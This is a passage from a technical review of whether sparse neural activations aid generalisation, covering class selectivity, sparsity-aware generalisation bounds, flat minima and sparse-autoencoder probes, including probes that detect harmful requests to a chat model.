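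Rotating a representation changes its sparsity but not its intrinsic dimension, so a low intrinsic dimension is not evidence that the code is sparse. Networks that generalise well may simplify their representations by lowering the intrinsic dimension without reducing the number of active units.

### Measuring class selectivity

Sparse codes are often attractive because people imagine one unit for cats, another for lorries and so on. The selectivity index measures how close a unit comes to this ideal. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, define it as

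selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation over all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class on average, and 1 if it responds to only one class.

The table applies the index to four possible units in a network that classifies images into ten equally common classes.

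| Unit | μ_max | μ_rest | Active for | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always active, three times as strongly for cats | 6 | 2 | 100% of images | 0.50 |
| Activation of 10 for 1% of images in every class | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% | 0 |
| Activation of 10 for 1% of cats and nothing else | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Activation of 1 for every image in five classes | 1 | 0.44 | 50% | 0.38 |

The last unit perfectly divides the ten classes into two groups of five, yet it has a lower index than the unit that is always active.

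### Removing selective units

Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more to a network by setting one unit at a time to zero and measuring the increase in test loss. In convolutional networks, they treated each feature map, the responses of one filter at every position, as a unit. In a network trained on MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in loss from removing it was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to increase the loss less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In a network trained on ImageNet, selective units were no more important than others.

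They also studied how much networks rely on single directions, where a direction is one unit or a weighted sum of units. They trained some networks on correct labels and others on partly random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising individual images. As they removed units at random, training accuracy fell faster in the networks that had memorised images. Among 192 networks trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels with various settings, those that tolerated removals better also had higher test accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.914.

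Removing a random 10% of a layer's units removes, on average, 10% of the units active for an input, whether 50 or 500 are active. The small number of active units per input is therefore not evidence that sparse codes generalise poorly. The experiments varied the labels and training settings but did not compare sparse codes with dense ones.

Removing units from a trained network can also understate their importance. If two units respond to cats in the same way, removing only one may have little effect, even though the network needs at least one of them. This method also doesn't test whether the network would have learned as well if selective units had never developed.

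### Penalising and rewarding selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided these problems by changing selectivity during training. They minimised

classification loss − α × average selectivity

where the average covers all hidden layers. A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. They trained 20 networks with each setting. The table gives the results of penalising selectivity in three convolutional networks. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

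| Network and data | Change in average selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | From 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 2.5 times lower | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20 times lower | Down about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5 times lower | Down 0.5 points |
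| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | Down about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest reward tested. With α = 5, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. Networks thus need little selectivity in individual units to classify well, and forcing more than they would naturally learn reduces accuracy.

One objection to the index is that it measures each unit separately, so it can miss a feature that several units represent together. The diagonal layer, one of the two on which the separability measures disagreed, is an example. If its codes run from (0, 1) to (99, 100) for class A, with the same pairs reversed for class B, each unit averages 49.5 for one class and 50.5 for the other. Each unit's selectivity is then only 0.01, although the two units together separate the classes perfectly. A network could therefore keep the penalty low by spreading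 selectivity over several units.

To check whether selectivity had merely shifted from single units to combinations of units, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the rotation of each layer that gave the highest selectivity. The highest value they found also fell as the penalty increased, so selectivity had not merely shifted, except perhaps in the last two convolutional layers, where the highest value hardly changed. These layers are close to the output, where the classes have to be separable, and they seem to have kept much of their class information in combinations of units.

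Selectivity may matter more at the start of training. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, then fell over the next few epochs in all but the last group of layers. Strongly penalising selectivity in the early and middle layers reduced accuracy considerably if the penalty applied from the beginning, but hardly at all if it began after one to five epochs. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs did not help. Throughout training, removing selective units from the last group of layers did more damage than removing random ones.

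### Why selectivity experiments are not tests of sparsity

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether rewarding selectivity lowers accuracy by making codes sparser, since a unit can become more selective by staying silent for most inputs. In ResNet20 at α = 0.7, accuracy had fallen by 5 points while most units were still active for more than 80% of images. In ResNet18, too, accuracy dropped well before many units became silent for half the images or more. Rewarding selectivity also caused some units in ResNet20 to die, but an activation function that prevented dead units did not restore accuracy.

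This check treated each whole feature map as one unit. A map probably counts as active if any of its positions is active, just as pooling can make a sparse code dense. The activations at individual positions could therefore have become sparser without changing these figures.

The drop in accuracy is still poor evidence against the generalisation claim, because the experiment controlled selectivity but not sparsity. For the same reason, the gain from penalising selectivity does not show that denser codes generalise better. A test of either idea has to control the sparsity of the activations directly, as Glorot and colleagues did with their L1 penalty.

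## Generalisation bounds that depend on sparsity

Several groups have tried to prove that sparse networks must generalise well under stated conditions, which would go further than comparing the test errors of particular sparse and dense networks. They use generalisation bounds, which guarantee that, with high probability over the random choice of training examples, a classifier's error on new data exceeds its training error by at most a stated amount.

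The simplest case is a classifier that someone chose before seeing any of the m examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on new data exceeds its error on the examples by at most

√(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), this is 1.2 percentage points. Training makes the problem harder, because it picks a classifier that suits the examples. If it picks from H possible classifiers, the limit becomes

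√((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 79,400 weights. If each weight takes 8 bits to store, there are 2⁶³⁵²⁰⁰ possible networks. With 55,000 training images, the formula then limits the gap to 200 percentage points. This bound is vacuous because a classifier's error can't exceed 100%.

A valid bound has to depend on something besides the number of active units. If only five of the 100 hidden units are active for an input, deleting the other 95 leaves the output unchanged, so for that input the network acts like one with 3,970 weights. Putting that number into the formula would give a limit of 45 percentage points, but the limit would be invalid because other inputs activate other units, and all 79,400 weights can affect the training error. Codes can also be sparse without any generalisation, as in the code with one unit per training image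 and in Li and colleagues' transformers trained on random labels.

### A smaller network for each input

Muthukumar and Sulam (2023), in *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks*, add a requirement that inactive units stay inactive when the weights change slightly. They study ordinary ReLU networks without biases. For each input, they remove the inactive units and the weights into and out of them. If 50 of 1,000 units are active in each of two successive layers, only 2,500 of the million weights between the layers matter for that input.

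A unit whose total is just below zero could switch on after a tiny change, so it does not count as safely inactive. To measure how safe a unit is, Muthukumar and Sulam divide its total by upper limits on the lengths of its weight vector and the layer's input. Suppose four units have scaled totals of −0.5, −0.4, −0.02 and 0.4. If the input and the weights each change by up to 5% of their limits, a scaled total can move by at most 1.05 × 1.05 − 1 = 0.1025. Of the three units that output zero, only the first two are therefore safely inactive. The theorem requires three times this distance below zero on the training examples, to leave room for new inputs that bring the totals closer to zero.

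For a network with K hidden layers, the bound has the form

test error ≤ A + 2K·B + Õ(√(KL/m))

- A is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong or gets right by too small a margin.
- B is the share of training examples for which some layer has too few safely inactive units.
- KL measures how far the trained weights are from a prior, a set of weights chosen without using the m examples.

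The symbol Õ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. If Wₖ and Pₖ are the trained and prior weights of layer k,

KL = Σₖ ‖Wₖ − Pₖ‖² / 2σₖ²

where σₖ is the amount of random noise that the layer's weights can tolerate. The reasoning is that a network that tolerates a lot of noise does not depend on precise values of its weights, so training had less opportunity to tailor them to individual examples. Safely inactive units block some of the noise, which allows a larger σₖ.

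How much this helps depends on the other layers. With one hidden layer of d₁ units, of which s are safely inactive, and d₀ inputs, σ² is roughly inversely proportional to

½[(d₁ − s) ln d₁ + d₀ ln d₀]

For 784 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, raising s from 0 to 900 roughly halves this quantity and reduces √(KL/m) by about 30%, if all else, including the weights, stays the same. Even 990 inactive units would reduce √(KL/m) by only 34%, because all 784 input pixels still count. Sparsity also lowers the margin required in A. One can choose s after training to get the best bound, with a small added penalty in the bound, but more examples fail the requirement in B as s increases. Setting s to 0 is always allowed and gives a bound that ignores sparsity.

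The KL term also prevents the bound from being small for a network that memorises its training images. The term adds up the squared changes to all the weights, including those of units that are inactive for most inputs. If a network has one unit per training image, each with a weight vector of length 1, the squared distance of the weights from a prior centred at zero grows in proportion to the number of images, m. KL/m therefore does not shrink as m grows, however sparse the code is.

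### How the bound became non-vacuous

Muthukumar and Sulam trained networks with one hidden layer of 100 to 1,000 units on up to 55,000 MNIST images. They added a penalty on the distance between the trained weights and the prior, which kept the KL term small. When the prior weights were all zero, the bound was close to 100%. They obtained non-vacuous bounds for the network with 100 hidden units by using the weights of a network trained on 5% of the data as the prior.

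This is legitimate because the error terms in the bound exclude the images used to train the prior. But much of the learning then takes place before the bound applies. The prior network was trained without the other 95% of the images, so the formula for a single fixed classifier applies to it. With 95% confidence, its error on new data exceeds its error on those images by at most about 0.5 percentage points, whether its activations are sparse or dense.

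The experiments varied the width of the network and the number of examples, but not the sparsity. Recomputing the bound with s = 0 for the same networks would show how much sparsity contributed.

Muthukumar and Sulam measured how sparse the networks were by calculating the share of weights that remained after they removed the safely inactive units. This share was smaller in wider networks, which they think is why the bound did not grow drastically with width. The pattern was clearest for very small changes to the weights, such as 0.01%. But σₖ is proportional to the size of the change, so for the same s, √(KL/m) is 100 times as large for changes of 0.01% as for changes of 1%. Units that stay inactive only under such small changes therefore do little to tighten the bound.

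### Sparse coding with a learned dictionary

In sparse coding, a slight change can make the optimisation choose different dictionary vectors, so the codes can be unstable. Mehta and Gray (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding*, proved the first generalisation bounds for systems that learn a dictionary and a linear predictor together from labels. Their bounds hold if the codes are stable on the training data.

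A dictionary vector stays out of a code as long as its dot product with the residual, the part of the input that the code does not reconstruct, is smaller than a limit, which is λ when the objective halves the reconstruction error. For example, with dictionary vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and λ = 0.1, the input (1, 0) has the code (0.9, 0) and leaves a residual of (0.1, 0). The second vector's dot product with this residual is 0.08, which is 0.02 below the limit.

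Mehta and Gray call this distance the s-margin, where s is the number of vectors that may be active. It is unrelated to a classifier's margin. The s-margin of a training set is the smallest s-margin of any training example. They proved that if it exceeds τ, the inactive vectors stay inactive as long as the dictionary changes by no more than τ²λ/43. In the example, this limit is less than one part in a million.

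Their bound for dictionaries with more vectors than the input has dimensions also requires

m > 387 / (margin² × λ)

In this example, the condition would require about 9.7 million training images. The s-margin cannot exceed λ, so the condition can hold only if m is greater than 387/λ³. With the 60,000 images in MNIST, this rules out any λ below about 0.19, even if every inactive vector is at right angles to the residual.

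When the condition holds, the main term of the bound scales as √(dk/m), up to a logarithmic factor, for d-dimensional inputs and a dictionary of k vectors. This term does not depend on the sparsity level s, which appears in a smaller term proportional to √s/m. For MNIST images and 1,000 dictionary vectors, dk is 784,000, so with 60,000 examples the main term is vacuous at any level of sparsity.

A second bound does not depend on d, so it suits inputs with very many dimensions. It contains the term

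k√s / (μ√m)

where μ is small if some group of 2s dictionary vectors is nearly redundant. Reducing s from 40 to 10 would halve this term if μ stayed the same. But s is the largest number of non-zero entries in any example's code, so a single dense code can spoil the result. The bound also requires a second, unlabelled sample with equally sparse and stable codes, and it has another term of at least k√(log m / m). With 400 dictionary vectors and 60,000 examples, that term alone is above 5, so this bound is vacuous too.

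Mehta and Gray measured the s-margin in systems trained to tell the digit 4 from the other digits, with dictionaries of 50 to 400 vectors. When s was set to the largest number of non-zeros in any code, some inactive vector could be very close to entering a code. Increasing s slightly gave a margin clearly above zero. Codes learned from real data can therefore be stable in the required sense, but a positive margin may still be far too small to meet the sample-size condition.

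Another way to make the codes stable is to add a small L2 penalty to the L1 penalty. Mehta and Gray note that this would allow a much simpler proof, with no condition on the s-margin. With an L1 penalty alone, the codes can change abruptly, and one role of sparsity in their bounds is to limit the effect of these changes.

### Networks made sparse by their biases

In *Neural Networks with Sparse Activation Induced by Large Bias*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied networks whose sparsity they could control directly. The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units, and at the start of training every unit subtracts the same constant B from its weighted sum. For inputs of length 1 and standard normal weights, 50% of units are active at B = 0, 16% at B = 1 and 2.3% at B = 2. The networks are so wide that training barely changes any one unit, so the activations stay sparse.

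For a loss between 0 and 1, and a network trained until it fits the examples closely, the average loss on new data is at most

√(32 e^(−B²/2) · yᵀH⁻¹y / m) + Õ(1/√m)

Here y is the list of training labels. The entry of the matrix H for two inputs is their dot product plus 1, multiplied by the probability that a random unit is active for both.

Increasing sparsity by raising B from 0 to 2 reduces the factor e^(−B²/2) from 1 to 0.14, but it also makes the entries of H smaller and therefore those of H⁻¹ larger. Yang and colleagues point out that the two effects cancel in the worst case. They conclude that sparsity does not hurt generalisation, which is weaker than saying that it helps.

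One effect can even outweigh the other. Suppose the training inputs are mutually orthogonal, with equal numbers of labels +1 and −1. If p is the share of active units, yᵀH⁻¹y equals m/(2p − p²), and the first term of the bound can be calculated exactly.

| B | Active units | First term of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.5 |
| 1 | 16% | 8.1 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 9.8 |

All three values are vacuous, as they should be, because a network can learn very little about one input from others at right angles to it. But the bound gets looser as the network becomes sparser.

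The theorem also requires the network's width to grow with the sixth power of the number of examples. For 60,000 examples, that is more than 10²⁸ units, ignoring constants. If H depends on B as Yang and colleagues assume, the required width also grows in proportion to e^(2B²), so a network with B = 2 would need to be about 3,000 times as wide as one with B = 0.

They also trained networks of realistic size on MNIST, with six layers of 1,024 units. Accuracy was 97.9% with ordinary biases and fell to 97.7% and 97.3% as larger biases made the activations sparser. The theorem does not cover these networks, which needed an extra normalisation step because the large biases otherwise made the signal fade from layer to layer. The results agree with the theory only in that a good deal of sparsity reduced accuracy only slightly.

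### Flat minima

Another argument connects sparsity to generalisation through flatness. A network is at a flat minimum if small changes to its weights hardly increase the training loss. A common measure of flatness is the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss along each weight and is lower at flatter minima. Many researchers believe that flat minima generalise better, for much the same reason that Muthukumar and Sulam's bound is tighter for networks that tolerate noise.

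Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, derived an exact relation between flatness and the number of active units. For a ReLU unit, the gradient of the loss with respect to the incoming weights is the layer's input x multiplied by gᵢ, the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's activation. If the unit is inactive, the gradient is zero. For one input, the squared length of the whole layer's gradient is therefore

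number of active units × ‖x‖² × average gᵢ² over the active units

For example, if ‖x‖² is 10 and three active units have g values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, the squared length is 3 × 10 × 0.03 = 0.9. Averaging over the training set and rearranging gives

average number of active units = (average squared gradient) / (average of ‖x‖²gᵢ² over active units)

With the usual classification loss, the average squared gradient equals the trace of the Hessian plus a similar term for the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Peng and colleagues call this sum the augmented flatness, although lower values mean a flatter loss. In a transformer, which applies the same weights to every word or image patch, this equality holds for a hypothetical copy of the network with separate weights for each word or patch.

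The relation holds whatever caused the sparsity, so it cannot establish that flatness makes activations sparse. Multiplying a ReLU layer's incoming weights and biases by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's predictions and active units unchanged, but makes the curvature along the incoming weights 100 times lower. The gᵢ² values are also 100 times lower, so the ratio stays the same.

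Peng and colleagues measured both parts of the ratio while training vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The augmented flatness rose, which means that the networks became less flat by this measure, but the denominator rose faster, so the activations became sparser. Late in training on ImageNet, the activations became somewhat denser again.

Peng and colleagues propose that training favours flat minima, which contributes to sparsity. They do not argue that sparsity makes minima flat. They cite earlier work to support the claim that flatness helps generalisation, but do not test it themselves. If they are right, flatness could lead to both sparsity and good generalisation, which would then occur together even if sparsity had no effect on test error. Making a network sparser by other means, such as an L1 penalty, might not make its minima flatter.

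They also changed the networks to lower the ratio, by keeping the inputs to the feed-forward layers large, adding extra biases and replacing ReLU with a function that rises more steeply. The table shows the share of active units on test data and the test results. Places365 is a collection of scene photographs, and C4 is a collection of web text.

| Network and data | Active units, ordinary | Active units, modified | Test result, ordinary | Test result, modified |
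|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, ImageNet | 8.7% | 5.5% | 77.35% accuracy | 76.77% accuracy |
| Swin-Base, ImageNet | 5.7% | 4.1% | 79.75% accuracy | 79.82% accuracy |
| ViT-Large, Places365 | 3.9% | 1.8% | 54.81% accuracy | 54.60% accuracy |
| T5-Base, C4 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 4.88 loss | 4.78 loss |

A fifth network, trained to match images with captions, also became sparser, but its loss rose from 0.984 to 1.067. Of the five sparser networks, three did slightly worse and two did slightly better, with one training run for each. Peng and colleagues attribute T5's improvement to the extra biases and the new activation function, which let the network compute more complex functions.

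### From a tighter bound to a lower test error

Even a valid bound that tightens with sparsity would not show that making a network sparser lowers its test error, because the bound can tighten without the error falling.

| | Denser network | Sparser network |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 1% | 3% |
| Limit on the gap | 60 points | 40 points |
| Bound on test error | 61% | 43% |
| Actual gap | 1 point | 1 point |
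| Actual test error | 2% | 4% |

The bound improved by 18 points while the test error doubled. Sparsity made it harder to fit the training data, and both bounds on the generalisation gap were too loose to reflect the actual gap. The actual gap can also move in the opposite direction to what the bounds suggest. In Asghari and colleagues' experiments, top-k networks had larger gaps than ordinary ReLU networks of the same width.

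One could test the bounds in practice by training many ReLU networks of the same width on the same data, with L1 penalties of different strengths on their activations. All of them should reach the same training error, so that differences in test error reflect differences in the generalisation gap, which is test error minus training error. Some should train on partly wrong labels, because on clean MNIST digits the gap is often below one percentage point, which leaves little for a bound to predict. For each network, one would compute Muthukumar and Sulam's bound with the best value of s and with s = 0, then compare both results with the measured gap.

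If the networks with more safely inactive units had smaller generalisation gaps, and the full bound ranked the networks more accurately than the version with s = 0, the sparsity term would be helping to predict generalisation. If both versions ranked them equally well, the distance from the prior and the classification margins would be enough to explain the ranking.

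## Classifying from sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lets researchers compare dense and sparse codes without retraining the network. The SAE converts one layer's activations into a longer, sparser code, and researchers train classifiers on both versions. Most of the evidence comes from language models.

### Training an SAE

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes a list of activations for every token. To train an SAE, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record the activations x at one layer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write the encoder and decoder as

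f = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

where f is the code, x̂ is the reconstruction, and σ is the ReLU or a variant of it. Training adjusts the weights W and biases b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

A standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained with a reconstruction loss and an L1 penalty on its hidden activations, which are the two parts of the sparse coding objective. A top-k SAE has no L1 penalty and limits the number of active units directly, as Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoders did. Many SAEs also have an extra loss term that discourages dead units. Researchers usually call the hidden units of an SAE its features, and they report the average number of active features per token as L0.

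*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) uses a small language model that sorts news articles by topic as its example. Each token has 768 activations, and the SAE has 6,144 features, of which eight (0.13%) can be active at once. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes SAEs with about 16,000 features and others with a million.

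### What a sparse translation can add

An SAE can only make the information in the activations easier to use. A linear probe on the reconstruction multiplies it by some weights v, and

v·x̂ = (W_decᵀv)·f + v·b_dec

so every linear probe on the reconstruction is also a linear probe on the code. If the reconstruction were perfect, a probe on all the features could therefore separate the classes at least as well as any linear probe on the activations. A probe that uses only a few features has no such guarantee.

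SAE reconstructions lose some of the information in a model's activations, and this can hurt a classifier more on unfamiliar data. In a 2025 report, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues of Google DeepMind trained linear probes to detect harmful requests, both on a model's activations and on an SAE's reconstruction of them. They measured the AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random harmful request than to a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Using the reconstruction lowered the AUC by only 0.002 on new requests like those in training, but by 0.048 on requests of an unfamiliar kind.

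A probe on SAE features may need fewer training examples, which is the main reason to expect a benefit. A concept such as "this text is about Italy" might slightly change thousands of activations but switch on a single SAE feature. A probe on the activations would then have to learn thousands of weights, while a probe on the SAE features would need only one. Classifiers with an L1 penalty on their weights do well when so few features matter.

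*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* proves that a ReLU feature can be active for every example of a concept and for nothing else only if a flat boundary separates those examples from all others in the original activations. A dense linear probe could use the same boundary, so a single ReLU feature may reduce the number of examples needed to train a classifier, but it cannot separate classes that were not already linearly separable.

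Several features together can. The study includes an artificial concept whose examples are surrounded by those of other concepts, so that no flat boundary isolates it. It scores a group of features by precision (the share of the selected examples that belong to the concept) and recall (the share of the concept's examples that the group selects), combined as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

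The best single ReLU feature had an F1 of 0.41. Selecting only inputs where seven features were all active raised the F1 to 0.89. As in the XOR network, the gain comes from combining non-linear units.

### Features with more distinct responses

The most favourable evidence on separability concerns individual features. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured how differently each unit responds to different concepts. For K concepts, let fᵢ be the distribution of a unit's activation over examples of concept i, and let M be the average of these distributions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

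JSD = H(M) − (1/K) Σ H(fᵢ)

where H is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain a value is, in bits. The score for the unit is the Jensen-Shannon distance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

D = √(JSD / log₂K)

For example, suppose a unit is on for 50% of sports articles and 10% of business articles, and off for the rest. If the two topics are equally common, it is on for 30% of all articles. The divergence is 0.881 − (1 + 0.469)/2 = 0.147, and D is 0.38. A unit that responded identically to both topics would score 0.

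The score for a layer is the average over its units. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters.

| Code | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopaedia topics | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| SAE, 16,000 features, L0 = 285 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| SAE, 16,000 features, L0 = 116 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
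| SAE, 65,000 features, L0 = 197 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| SAE, 65,000 features, L0 = 93 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Every SAE scored higher than the original activations, and at each width the sparser SAE scored higher than the denser one. An SAE for a version of DeepSeek-R1 also scored higher than the activations on all five datasets.

Fereidouni and colleagues' scoring may exaggerate the effect of sparsity, because one rule gives a unit the maximum score of 1 whenever all its activations belong to a single concept. For example, a unit that is active for one sports article in a thousand and never for business articles scores 0.02 under the formula, since its output is nearly always zero for both topics, but the rule gives it 1. Sparser SAEs are likely to have more of these rarely active units.

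Distinct features were useful when the researchers tried to remove one concept from a model. They weakened each activation in proportion to the probability that it came from that concept, and measured selectivity as the loss of accuracy on the target concept minus the average loss on the others. For news topics, selectivity was 0.35 when they edited the original activations and 0.60 when they edited the sparser 65,000-feature SAE. The method was more selective in SAEs than in the original activations in 38 of 40 comparisons.

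But the scores did not predict which SAE would work better. At equal width, the denser SAE had the lower Jensen-Shannon score on every dataset, yet editing it with the same method was more selective in seven of ten cases by the accuracy measure.

### Why distinct features may not improve accuracy

Fereidouni and colleagues did not compare probe accuracy on the two codes. The Jensen-Shannon score is a poor guide to probe accuracy because, like the selectivity index, it treats each unit separately. Two deliberately extreme codes show how much the score and probe accuracy can diverge.

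| | Dense code | Sparse code |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 2 | 1,000 |
| Class A | (0, 1), (1, 2), … (99, 100) | One unit on, a different one for each thousandth of the class |
| Class B | (1, 0), (2, 1), … (100, 99) | All units off |
| Jensen-Shannon score | 0.10 | 1 |

The dense code is the diagonal layer described earlier. A linear probe separates its classes perfectly, but the score is low because each unit has almost the same range of values for both classes. In the sparse code, every unit activates only for class A, but a probe limited to 16 units can detect only 1.6% of that class. Even a probe on all 1,000 units, if trained on 100 examples of class A, could detect at most 10% of new examples, because the training examples would activate at most 100 units and the probe would give the rest no weight.

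A code can have a high score and still generalise poorly if each feature covers a small part of a class. Rotating a code also changes its score without changing what a linear probe can separate.

### Probes on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) is the broadest comparison of SAE probes with dense probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues assembled 113 binary classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They took the activations of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 at the last token of each text.

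Each SAE probe was a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, trained on the k features whose average activation differed most between the classes in the training data. The value of k was 16 for probes that are easy to interpret and 128 for better performance. The competing methods, which used the dense activations, were logistic regression with an L2 penalty, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

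With so many methods and datasets, some SAE probe will score best on some dataset by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to the five dense methods available for selection would improve results. For each dataset, they chose the method with the highest validation AUC, first without SAE probes and then with them, and compared the test AUC of the two choices. Validation data would be misleading when labels were wrong or the data had shifted, so in those settings they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

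| Condition | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples, balanced classes | Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average AUC |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples in one class | No meaningful improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to 50% of training labels flipped | No meaningful improvement |
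| Distribution shift | Eight test sets with changes such as translation | SAE probes often did worse |

The result for scarce data is the strongest evidence against the idea that sparse features reduce the number of labelled examples a classifier needs. Sparse coding had beaten the soft threshold on photographs when labels were scarce, but here the sparse features had no such advantage over dense activations. The SAE probes did have a chance to help, since the validation procedure selected them for up to 40 datasets in some conditions.

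Less sparse SAEs, those with a higher L0, gave better probes. Probes also did better when they used more features, but the total number of features in the SAE mattered little. Kantamneni and colleagues used the largest available L0 at each width for their main tests, so a choice of overly sparse codes does not explain why the SAE probes did worse.

Class information may be spread over many features. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) tested the 512 most active features of an SAE for a small language model reading film reviews. The statistical test, designed to keep false discoveries to about 10%, selected 129 features as informative about whether a review was positive, so a probe with 16 features would have to leave most of them out.

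### Looking more closely at the SAE probes 

A single SAE feature had an AUC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature responded to the English phrase but not to the French one.

They also considered whether SAE probes did badly on shifted data because the probes included irrelevant features. A language model ranked eight features by relevance to the task, using written descriptions of each. On two of the three tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC, by 0.02 and 0.05. These gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift.

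A more promising case involved a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. 25% of the labels were wrong, according to the majority vote of three large language models. Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE feature, a 128-feature SAE probe and ordinary logistic regression, using the original labels for training. The single feature agreed with the vote most often on the mislabelled sentences, and logistic regression least often. But the three were about equally accurate over all sentences, so the single feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

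A team at Anthropic had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes. The team took each feature's highest activation over all the tokens of a text, which lets a probe use information from anywhere in the text. They did the same with the dense activations, but the maximum of one dense activation means little if concepts are spread over many of them. Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking the maximum raised the share of 60 datasets on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they let the dense probe learn how much weight to put on each token, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak dense baseline.

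These tests do not show whether a probe on all of an SAE's features would do better. Kantamneni and colleagues mention one study in which such probes, given only whether each feature was active, beat dense probes on safety-related tasks. However, the SAE probes in that study used activations from many tokens, whereas the dense probes used activations from only one.

### Detecting harmful requests

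Smith and colleagues tested whether probes could detect harmful intent in requests to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model, including requests of a kind absent from the training data. They chose this task because they expected SAEs to have an advantage, reasoning that a probe with few features would be less able to pick up accidental differences between the training classes.

The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are text added to get around a model's safeguards. Some harmless examples contained harmful text but asked only for something innocuous, such as a word count. The 3,850 examples in the shifted test set came from other datasets and had different jailbreaks and different innocuous instructions.

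A dense linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the shifted data. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it and did nearly perfectly on new examples of the same kind, but were distinctly worse on the shifted data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed about half the gap to the dense probe.

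The dense probe was almost perfect, so the SAE probes could only match it or do worse. A worse result on shifted data is still informative, because the researchers had predicted the opposite.

They offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help a probe that uses few features. The SAE may also have missed relevant concepts or learned distorted versions of them. Or it may represent accidental patterns as cleanly as relevant ones, so limiting the number of features would not exclude them.

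In a discussion of the report, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that such experiments do not test the quality of SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a probe on a few of them might not generalise much better than a dense one. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. This makes them less decisive about SAEs in general, but they come close to testing the generalisation claim.

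SAEs did help reveal flaws in the training data. While inspecting the features that best separated the two training sets, Smith and colleagues noticed one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the main comparison, which presumably improved the dense probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues were also able to find such flaws with ordinary probes, by looking at the highest-scoring texts.

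### Data with known concepts

With a real language model, nobody knows which concepts an SAE should find. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso avoided this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known concepts. Each concept is a direction in a 768-dimensional space, and each activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions for the concepts present, of which there are 34 on average. Some concepts tend to occur together, and some occur only when a more general one does, just as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

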